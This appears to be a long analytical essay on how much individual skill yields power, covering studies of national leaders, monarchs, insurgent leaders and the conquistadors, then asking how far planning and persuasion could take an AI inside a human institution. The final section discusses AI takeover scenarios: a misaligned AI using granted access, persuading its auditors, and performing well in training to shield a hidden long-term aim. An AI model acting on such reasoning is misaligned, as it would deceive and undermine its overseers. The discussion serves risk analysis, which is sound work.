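*T* is the number of years in each period (5), σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth (about 6 percentage points), and θ is the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. Setting *J* to 1.31 gives a θ of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, such a leader would leave the country about 16% richer than an average leader would. But the same figures imply that leaders account for only about 6% of the variance in yearly growth.

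Jones and Olken detected the effect in autocracies, where they put it at 2.1 points, but not in democracies. Among autocracies, it was strong in those without political parties and absent in those with them. The effect also appeared larger among autocrats who had seized power in a coup, but this was clear in only one of the two statistical tests.

"Quality" here means anything about a leader that affects growth, including beliefs and aims. In Mozambique, income per head shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land and fought a rebel movement. After he died in 1986, his successor, Joaquim Chissano, turned to free markets and made peace, and growth averaged 2.4%. Chissano clearly followed different policies, whether or not he was a more able leader.

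### Assassinations that succeed and fail

Failed assassinations are a useful comparison for successful ones because luck can decide whether a leader survives. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) used attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Reason's *Kill Joy* gives the totals as 298 attempts and 59 killings.

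Jones and Olken found that countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt. They also found effects on the intensity of small conflicts. Their earlier study of leaders' natural deaths found no unusual change in wars, but wars are so rare that its sample of 57 deaths may have been too small to reveal one.

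The result for autocrats suggests that some regimes depend on one person staying alive, so it bears more directly on power than any finding about growth. It doesn't show that these regimes depend on that person's skill, because an equally talented successor would still lack the dead ruler's reputation and personal ties to the commanders. Part of the gap could also come from rulers who survived an attempt and then cracked down on their opponents.

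### How much apparent leadership is luck?

Leaders differ, but it is hard to tell which ones are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish the effect from zero for only about 45 of the roughly 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years.

Individual leaders' effects on growth are hard to measure because yearly growth is so erratic. Easterly and Pennings's simulations use a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for differences between leaders and 5 points for yearly luck. Over a six-year term, good and bad years partly cancel out, which reduces the luck to about 2 points, but that is still more than the typical difference between leaders. Longer terms reduce the luck further, but if one leader has ruled for most of the period with data, there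 is little evidence of how the country would have grown under anyone else.

In the simulations, a leader whose country grew one percentage point faster than another's had contributed only about 0.18 points more on average. Judging leaders by average growth in office produced a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 points from assuming that all leaders were equally good. Easterly and Pennings's best method reduced the error only to 1.3 points. They found that autocrats differ from one another more than democratic leaders do, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, so individual autocrats were no more likely to stand out.

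Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that uses every change of leader and does not need to know why any of them left. It works as follows:

1. Measure how much of the variation in growth is explained by knowing which leader was in office each year.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each leader's time in office.
3. Measure how well the shuffled leaders explain the same growth figures.
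4. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the false order does better than the true one.

Suppose leader A governed for two years and leader B for the third, and growth was 4%, 4% and 1%. The true order of leaders explains all of the variation in growth, because growth was the same in both of A's years. If B is moved to the first year and the growth figures stay in place, A's two years have growth of 4% and 1%, and the leaders explain only a quarter of the variation. The true order could explain more in one country by luck, but if it consistently did so across many countries, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

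The shuffling is necessary because leaders can seem to explain a lot even when they have no effect. In data on American cities, the mayor's identity explained 60.8% of the variation in employment growth. With the mayors in random order, the figure was still 60.6%, because employment has long upswings and downswings that any set of terms will partly match.

The true order of national leaders explained 27.5% of the variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4% for shuffled orders. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the true order did. The evidence that leaders affect growth was strong for countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy, borderline for countries that were always autocracies, and absent for those that were always democracies.

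Berry and Fowler conclude that leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth. This overstates leaders' share of the variance, because the simulations behind the figure compare standard deviations instead of variances. For example, if leader effects have a standard deviation one ninth that of the random noise, the simulations count them as a tenth of the variation. As a share of the variance, 24% becomes about 9%, not far from the 6% implied by the study of deaths in office.

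### Monarchs who inherited the job

None of these methods measures ability directly. Hereditary monarchy allows a better test because it gave the same office to people of very different ability. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. Its ability ratings come from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 classified monarchs as capable, incapable or in between.

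Woods knew how each reign had turned out, so he may have rated kings as clever because their countries did well. Ottinger and Voigtländer dealt with this by using only the part of the differences in ability that inbreeding predicts. Inbreeding lowers mental ability on average, and royal families did not know it was harmful. Carlos II of Spain, whom Woods called an imbecile, was as inbred as a child of siblings, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, was much less inbred, and Spain prospered.

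An increase of one standard deviation in a monarch's ability (slightly less than one step on Woods's scale) increased the state's territory by about 16% and its urban population by about 14%. More able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles.

Royal parents might have been more likely to marry relatives when their state was already in trouble, which would make inbreeding look more harmful than it was. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from marriages in earlier generations, and the results barely changed. They could not rule out every other way inbreeding might have led to failure. In an exploratory analysis, they estimate that about three quarters of the effect came through mental ability and a much smaller part through traits such as emotional stability.

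This study is the best available evidence that ability matters when position is held constant. However, the harm from inbreeding came mainly from the most inbred 30% of monarchs, so the study shows much more clearly what a state loses under an incapable ruler than what it would gain under a brilliant one.

A monarch's ability made no detectable difference where his power was substantially limited, usually by a parliament. Among unconstrained monarchs, an extra standard deviation of ability added about 14% to territory and 16% to urban population. Among constrained monarchs, the estimated effects were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. In England, abler monarchs were associated with better outcomes before 1600 but not afterwards, as the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution strengthened parliament.

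### Constraints or selection?

Democratic leaders may seem to make so little difference to growth because courts, parties and legislatures stop them from doing much, or because elections choose people who would all do much the same. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda developed the second idea in *Indispensable* (2012). He argued that a leader who has spent years rising through an organisation has passed so many rounds of selection that the runners-up would have behaved similarly. Leaders who skip this process, whom he called unfiltered, are more likely to be either outstanding or disastrous. One of his examples is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress when he defeated William Seward, a senator and former governor, for the Republican nomination in 1860.

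Strict selection can produce leaders who are much abler than the typical candidate but differ little from one another. Suppose ability is normally distributed and a perfectly accurate process promotes only the ablest 1% of candidates. The winners will average 2.7 standard deviations above the typical candidate, but their abilities will vary less than a third as much as those of all candidates. Replacing one winner with another would therefore change little, though replacing one with a random candidate could change a great deal. Berry and Fowler warn that this kind of range restriction may explain their null result for democracies.

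The evidence on monarchs helps separate the effect of constraints from that of selection. Kings inherited their thrones whether or not they had a strong parliament, so better selection can't explain why ability mattered less under parliaments. Constraints alone therefore seem able to remove the effect of ability. Selection may still add to this in modern democracies, but institutions that filter leaders strictly often also restrict what they can do, which is a difficulty for Mukunda's theory.

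| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation, weak constraints | Strong constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth, Jones and Olken | 2.1 points | None detected |
| Yearly growth, Berry and Fowler | About 2 points | None detected |
| Territory, Ottinger and Voigtländer | 14% | None detected |
| Urban population, Ottinger and Voigtländer | 16% | None detected |

The agreement in the table is impressive given how different the methods are, but an effect may still exist where the table lists "none detected". Berry and Fowler's test would often miss a modest effect. The growth studies also classify countries by their institutions while the leaders were in power. Some autocrats had abolished the parties or legislatures that might have restrained them, so the weak constraints were partly their own doing. Ottinger and Voigtländer avoided this problem by measuring constraints five to ten years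 before each reign began.

Constraints explain only some of the differences between the results. Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders in the poorest countries, where formal limits on rulers are often weak. They suggest that rulers of failing states may lack the means to change much. Berry and Fowler found that American governors affected state revenue and property crime but not incomes or employment. They also found that sports coaches clearly affected their teams' results, while company chief executives had little effect. A leader seems to need both freedom to act and an organisation that can carry out the leader's decisions.

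### Removing the leaders of armed groups

Evidence about insurgent leaders is more relevant to seizing power, since many of these leaders are trying to overthrow a government. In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston applied the logic of the assassination study to 118 government attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders, 46 of which succeeded. The attempts came from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003.

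*The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, Johnston's summary of his research from International Security, reports that removing an insurgent leader raised the chance that the insurgency would end within a year by roughly 25%, compared with failed attempts to remove one. Governments were also almost 33% more likely to win, and insurgents carried out fewer attacks.

In 2009 the political scientist Jenna Jordan had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that terrorist organisations rarely collapsed after losing their leaders, and she called the policy of targeting leaders misguided. Johnston objects that such studies set too high a standard, since a group can be badly weakened without collapsing. He adds that governments tend to catch leaders at turning points in a war, when the odds may already be changing. His own comparison has the weakness that, if the ablest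 leaders are the hardest to catch, the groups whose leaders escaped had better leaders to begin with, and some of their later success would not be due to the escape.

The two views are easier to reconcile if some groups depend on one person more than others do. Price found in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that removing a leader did less damage to older groups, and perhaps none once a group was old enough. Jordan argued in a later book, reviewed in War on the Rocks, that groups with an established bureaucracy and local support can survive losing a leader. In Sri Lanka, the communist JVP had neither the structure nor the people to replace its leader, Rohana Wijeweera. In both of its uprisings, in 1971 and the late 1980s, the movement quickly lost after the government captured him, because his subordinates could not carry out the operations he had planned.

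When a group loses its leader, it loses the leader's contacts, authority and knowledge of the plans as well as their skill. The studies therefore give a rough upper limit on how much the leader's skill contributed to the group at that moment, but they can't show how much a more skilful leader would have added.

### From using power to gaining it

Nearly all the people in these studies already led a state or an armed group when measurement began. The studies can therefore measure what difference they made as leaders, but not how much ability helped them become leaders. Skill at governing can also be separate from skill at taking power. Mao won a civil war and kept control of China until he died, yet economic growth averaged 1.7% a year under him and 5.9% afterwards. General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, has the clearest negative effect on growth in Easterly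 and Pennings's estimates. Foreign governments responded to his coup with sanctions that crippled the economy.

The finding about constraints probably applies to attempts to seize power better than any of the estimates of effect size do. A king with a strong parliament needed other people's agreement to raise money or fight a war, and his own ability made little measurable difference. A plotter outside the leadership needs even more agreement, from officers who owe him nothing. But plotters can choose whom to approach and when to act, whereas a king usually could not choose his parliament.

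## What do small groups that conquered empires show?

Hernán Cortés had more choice than most plotters about whom to approach. He landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and no position in the Aztec state, and found that many of the empire's subjects and neighbours resented it. Just over two years later, the Aztec capital fell to an army he had helped to assemble. Such cases may show how far a small group can get when it starts outside the institutions it wants to control, although a conquest by foreigners is not a coup.

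In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each took vast power with few men. In his view they had only modest advantages in technology and in "strategic and diplomatic cunning", knew little about the places they attacked, and quarrelled with their own side throughout. He used their conquests to challenge a common argument about AI, which he summarised as saying that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On that argument, a would-be conqueror must start out as something like a major state, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. The research project AI Impacts published the post, which Kokotajlo based on Wikipedia articles. He warned that it proves nothing about AI.

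### The three conquests

Most of the figures below are Kokotajlo's. The rest come mainly from historians discussed later in this section and from Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Search for Other Mexicos*.

| | Cortés, Mexico | Pizarro, Peru | Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European force | About 500 at first, 900–1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | Empire of several million | Empire of over nine million | Port cities and larger states |
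| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 at the final siege | Some Inca generals, thousands of other Andean soldiers | Sides in local conflicts |
| Epidemic | During the war | Before the Spaniards arrived | None |
| Reinforcements | A rival's army, then at least eleven ships | Several columns | More support from home than the other two |

Cortés had sailed without permission from the governor of Cuba. According to HistoryNet, he marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters. He fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. In November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the emperor Moctezuma. The next spring a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors.

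While Cortés was away, the Spaniards he had left in the capital, Tenochtitlan, massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards died as they fled, roughly as many as Cortés had landed with. He regrouped in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the region, then besieged the city until it surrendered on 13 August 1521.

In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons had fought a civil war. In 1532 Pizarro ambushed the winner, Atahualpa, and held him for a ransom equal to about fifty years of Europe's gold and silver production. He then killed Atahualpa, allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet emperors. One of these emperors, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. Inca resistance ended only in 1572.

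Albuquerque had the narrower aim of controlling the Indian Ocean's trade by seizing its main ports. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, though Kokotajlo describes the plan as complete by that year.

These cases refute the claim that a conqueror must start out with most of the power, but they don't show that a tiny army can beat a huge one. By Kokotajlo's figures, the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors at the final siege, and Cortés's coalition may have been about the same size. An explanation of his victory therefore has to cover how he came to have such a coalition.

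### Who did the fighting?

According to the historian Matthew Restall, the conquistadors created the myth of an "astonishing" Spanish victory to promote themselves. He estimates in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers at the siege. Most of the others were subjects of the Aztec empire. Publishers Weekly's review of his best-known book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, concludes that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives".

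The allies had their own aims. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that a dominant city in the region usually taxed the places it defeated but left their politics and religion alone. Tlaxcala's leaders had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. Tlaxcala still kept a degree of self-government for the rest of the century in return for its help.

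It is unclear whether the Spaniards recruited local leaders or local leaders recruited them. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reports that Restall now regrets using the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often formed the alliances. Tlaxcala may have seen Cortés as useful against an old enemy.

Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been crushed without allies, but argues that their technology kept those allies loyal. In open country, men with steel armour and horses were almost unbeatable. During the fighting with Tlaxcala, Cortés burned more than ten villages, one with over 3,000 houses, and the Tlaxcalans then asked for peace. Ships mattered even more, because they could keep bringing men, horses and gunpowder.

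On this account, the Spanish had more than a modest advantage in technology. One reader of Kokotajlo's post quoted a military historian who thought that horses, steel or ocean-going ships would each probably have been enough for the conquest. But according to Dyck, R. Alan Covey gives technology less weight in his history of the Inca conquest, and notes that the Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder.

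The allies seem to have stayed for much the same reason as the Ghanaian officers whom Singh interviewed, who wanted to be on the winning side. At the end of June 1521, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and sacrificed them, and tens of thousands of allied warriors went home. They came back in July. Restall connects their return with the defenders' retreat into one corner of the city, while Townsend points out that Cortés had just received another shipload of powder and crossbows. Either development would have made a Spanish victory look more likely.

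### How much of it was skill?

Kokotajlo supports his case for cunning by imagining that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better, and concludes that the Spaniards must have had something besides equipment. But the warriors would also have had no ships coming to support them. If Townsend is right about why the allies stayed, the warriors might have failed however cunning they were.

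Even if the historians' reply is right, Cortés showed some skill. He learned through interpreters that many peoples hated the Aztecs, and he saw how to use this. He also kept a quarrelsome coalition going after a disaster that could have ended it. Perhaps the clearest example of his skill is that he turned Narváez's force, which had been sent to arrest him, into reinforcements. Malintzin, the enslaved woman who interpreted for him, deserves part of the credit for his diplomacy.

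Cortés's most famous trick, taking Moctezuma prisoner, may not have happened the way he told it. In his letters, he seized Moctezuma about a week after arriving and ruled the empire through him for more than five months. Townsend thinks Cortés was Moctezuma's guest until about April 1520, and took him prisoner only when Narváez's arrival left Cortés with nothing to lose. Cortés had a strong motive to change the date. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war. Claiming that Moctezuma had submitted early let Cortés call the later uprising treason and helped him excuse his illegal expedition.

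Moctezuma seems to have judged the situation better than he does in the traditional story. He had the coast watched from 1517, sent painters to record how many men and horses had landed, and received constant reports as the Spaniards approached. Townsend argues that he let them into the city because a battle just outside it would have killed many people, and his subjects might have rebelled if he could not win quickly. The gap in cunning between the Spanish and local leaders may therefore have been small in Mexico, but it looks wider in Peru, where Atahualpa walked into an ambush.

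Kokotajlo attributes the gap to experience. He considers it implausible that one small region produced so many exceptional commanders at once. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. He also cites Japan, where the Dutch warned the government before the American fleet arrived in 1853, and which kept its independence. He puts little weight on this example because Japan may also have been more united and the Americans less greedy.

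If experience was the main advantage, the conquests show what a society's accumulated know-how can do but reveal little about one person's talent. The historian Stefan Rinke, whose book Dyck reviews, calls Cortés a "typical representative" of the minor nobles seeking their fortunes in the Americas. Townsend goes further and says that if Cortés had failed, another expedition would soon have conquered the Aztecs. Townsend's claim, like Plekhanov's about Napoleon, is about whether someone would have succeeded, so it leaves open how likely Cortés himself was to succeed.

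### Disease and the Portuguese exception

In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. By some estimates, Old World diseases killed 90% or more of the population there after contact. He also pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century. Africans already had immunity to these diseases, and Europeans needed quinine to survive malaria.

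Kokotajlo replied that the conquistadors would still have been astonishingly outnumbered. If a small force can take over a region that had 10,000 times as many people before losing 90% of them, it can still take over one with 1,000 times as many. Barnett answered that power does not shrink in proportion to population, because a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command and so may have far less than a tenth of its former strength.

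The figure of 90% covers decades of epidemics, and fewer people had died by the time of the fighting. Barnett later cited a death rate of 40% for the Aztecs. In Mexico the disease struck both coalitions, so it may not have changed the balance between them much. In Peru it had already killed the emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

Kokotajlo also argued that Cortés had made much progress before smallpox arrived. This is less convincing if, as Townsend believes, Cortés spent most of those months as a guest. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. The concession seems right for Peru, at least.

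Albuquerque's victories involved neither an epidemic nor a civil war, so Barnett's main objection doesn't apply to them. Barnett replied that Albuquerque mostly took trading ports, not civilisations, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo pointed out that Malacca was itself a state, with many more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had.

Technology is harder to rule out. The military historian quoted in the comments considered Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the region. Another reader suggested that Portuguese sails worked better against the monsoon winds, though Kokotajlo did not understand why such a useful design had not reached the Indian Ocean centuries earlier. A fleet that controls the sea can attack one port at a time with its whole strength, so the size of the empires inland matters less. Albuquerque's case is good evidence that a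 small force can seize valuable places from much larger powers, but he did not take over those powers.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". He also says he had not heard of Albuquerque when he began the post. He predicted a third case from the first two and then found one. This tests his argument, but only weakly, because he was looking only for successes.

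In Florida, which then meant much of what is now the south-eastern United States, the Spaniards mostly failed. University of West Florida's *The Settlement of Spanish Florida* lists the expeditions. These are the six large ones that set out to settle the region or to find a site for settlement:

| Leader and date | People | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ponce de León, 1521 | 200 | Calusa warriors drove them off and fatally wounded him |
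| Ayllón, 1526 | 600 | Survivors fled after about a month; a quarter got back |
| Narváez, 1528 | About 300 on the march inland | Four reached Mexico City |
| De Soto, 1539–43 | About 600 | Half survived; no settlement |
| Luna, 1559–61 | 1,500 | A hurricane destroyed most of the fleet; the colony starved and withdrew |
| Menéndez, 1565 | 800 | Founded St Augustine |

Only one of the six succeeded, and it founded a town rather than conquering an empire. Narváez, who died on the 1528 expedition, had lost his army to Cortés eight years earlier. Hernando de Soto had served under Pizarro in Peru and hoped to find similar riches. He had Pizarro's example to follow and more than three times as many men, but he died without conquering anything. Townsend includes de Soto among the Europeans who won while heavily outnumbered. That may be true of his battles, but they did not give him control of the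 region.

Veterans failed elsewhere too. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led an expedition to the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Many of his people died crossing the Andes in the snow, and he found that a rival Spaniard had arrived first. According to Macmillan, the Spaniards concluded after a generation of exploration that there was "only one Mexico and one Peru".

De Soto's failure in Florida suggests that experience and equipment were not enough without a rich, centralised and divided state to conquer. Florida had no single ruler whose capture might paralyse a government, and no capital that tens of thousands of resentful subjects wanted to destroy. Hunger and storms also did much of the damage. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that Florida had no empire to conquer, but that would make success depend on a structural condition.

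A fair sample would include every small expedition that set out to take territory in a given period, whether or not it succeeded. The Spanish crown issued contracts for many conquests in advance, so a historian could start with those and add unauthorised ventures like Cortés's. For each expedition, the historian would record its size, its allies and reinforcements, the state of the society it attacked, and who held power there ten years later. The historian would do the same for the Portuguese attempts, including the one on Aden. To learn whether Europeans had any special advantage, the historian would also need to include small invading forces from elsewhere.

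Without such a list, the three conquests are compatible with a very low rate of success. If 100 expeditions each had an independent 5% chance of a spectacular victory, at least three would succeed almost nine times out of ten. Real expeditions were not independent. Pizarro learned from Cortés, and both drew on the same ships, weapons and colonies, so the three cases provide less information than three independent trials would.

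The conquests show that a few hundred outsiders can start a process that ends with their side ruling millions. The process took longer than the famous dates suggest. Restall argues that when Tenochtitlan surrendered, Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were better placed to dominate the region than the thousand or so Spaniards present, and the wars of conquest in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years.

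## How much would superior planning and persuasion give an AI inside a human institution?

Cortés could offer his allies horses, steel and a supply of ships, but an AI system working for a ministry, a company or an army has nothing comparable of its own. While people still hold all the offices, a system with aims its employers don't share may be more skilled than any of them, but its position consists of the access they give it: the files it can read, the systems it can operate and the people who ask for its advice.

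### Does intelligence bring power?

The best-known case for a large advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed several "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop, including strategising (making long-term plans for distant goals), social manipulation, hacking and technology research. Bostrom argued that an AI far ahead of people in such abilities could use them to acquire whatever else it needed, even from a weak starting position. More narrowly, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI with the wrong aims could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including its auditors' judgements.

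In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields but doubt that it would gain much from superior strategy. They argue that its rivals would be people with AI tools, and that societies do not choose their leaders mainly for intellect. In data from the Swedish army's entrance tests, men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

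Those scores suggest that intellect is one useful trait among many, but a very large amount of it could still matter. Suppose leadership depends equally on twelve independent traits, and chief executives are three standard deviations above average on the total. They would average about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, close to the Swedish figure. An AI that was six standard deviations above average on intellect and average on the other eleven traits would be 1.7 above average overall, ahead of about 96% of people but well behind the chief executives. It might also start below average on some of the other traits, such as being trusted.

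Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists trust, money, social standing and allies among the things besides intelligence that bring power. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. But Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what others have learned and at coordinating. She also imagines persuasive AI systems that have no property or votes, yet pose "a constant risk of people willingly handing them power".

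In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people became powerful through tools rather than raw intelligence. Institutions can therefore limit what even a very capable AI does, for example by auditing it and giving it only the access it needs. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

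Much of the evidence that the advantage would be small compares people with one another, so the limited range of human skill may skew it (range restriction). Grace replies that people already differ widely. In chess, the best players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst. But chess programs are now far stronger than the best players, so a wide human range does not rule out much greater skill beyond it.

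Capability and power are also harder to separate if people give a system more access because it is capable. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan has himself described a future in which company heads leave most or all of the big decisions to AI. An AI making those decisions would have much of a chief executive's power.

### Planning

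Barak and Edelman mainly argue that skill at long-term planning has diminishing returns because the world is unpredictable. Advanced models greatly improve weather forecasts for the next few days, but at long range they do little better than simple averages. Politics may be even harder to predict, since it depends on many people reacting to one another. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each works only if the planner correctly predicts how somebody will respond. A planner who is right 80% of the time completes the plan 11% of the time. If chance events prevent anyone from being right more than 85% of the time, even the best possible planner completes it only 20% of the time.

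This is a good argument against elaborate schemes, but a planner can also revise the plan after each step. Stalin could gain power without knowing in 1922 whom he would be fighting in 1928, as long as he kept making appointments that left him a little stronger and noticed when his rivals fell out. An AI that was only good at choosing the next step could do something similar if its post let it build up influence. A reader's comment under Barak and Edelman's essay adds that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that worked, while Barak and Edelman have to cast doubt on all of them. That is fair, though the AI would also have to recognise the right strategy before trying it.

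Barak and Edelman also doubt that systems trained on short tasks would develop long-term aims. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, a commenter describes one way this could happen. A system that acquired a long-term aim during training would have a reason to perform well on its short tasks, so that further training did not change the aim.

Recent results support the prediction that AI would become very good at short-horizon work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 freelance projects. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025 and 15.8%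 in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the company's newest model.

The projects are worth $600 on average, and each ends in a product that a client can inspect. None involves holding a coalition together for years while opponents try to break it up. The scores are therefore good evidence about staff work, which any political plan needs, but weak evidence about political strategy.

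Chess is a strategic game with an opponent, and giving people AI tools did not keep them useful in it for long. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but that the people in such teams are probably now superfluous.

The board game Diplomacy resembles politics in that its seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. In 2022 Cicero, a program built by Meta, played 40 anonymous online games against people. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. But Diplomacy players start with roughly equal strength and command their own armies, so the result measures skill among near equals. An AI in a ministry would start with far less authority than the minister.

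### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues, which measured opinions on a 100-point scale. Conversations moved people 41% to 52% further than a written message from the same model, and about 40% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a system combining all the helpful techniques could move people by an estimated 16 points, or 26 points if they had disagreed at first.

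Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to their persuasive effect. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one point. If those trends continue, larger size or better knowledge of the listener will not be enough to make models irresistible.

People are harder to persuade about candidates they already know. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*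 reports that the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points.

These studies don't show whether a skilled person could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans* compared AI with people who had strong reasons to win, including prizes of up to £1,000. The participants included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare. Many later returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

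| Persuader | Change in listeners' agreement, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. In a spoken meeting or a one-page memo, an AI might therefore do no better than an excellent human advocate. But an institution has few advocates as good as a world champion debater, and an AI could argue with thousands of people at once.

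The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This decline is a much bigger problem for someone who needs a committee's loyalty for years than for someone who needs its vote the same day.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition. An AI might therefore find it easier to get discontented officials to act than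 to make contented ones disloyal.

The comparison with canvassers also tested whether people would act, by letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. This counts slightly against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, since donors gave up their own money. But they gave up only pennies, and for a good cause, while an officer who joins a coup risks prison or death.

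All these experiments put people into a conversation about the issue, which an AI hiding its aims could rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This changed the result of a hypothetical vote on the policy by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though there was a slight shift on a finer scale. A single open argument at the end of the study moved a different group by 21 points.

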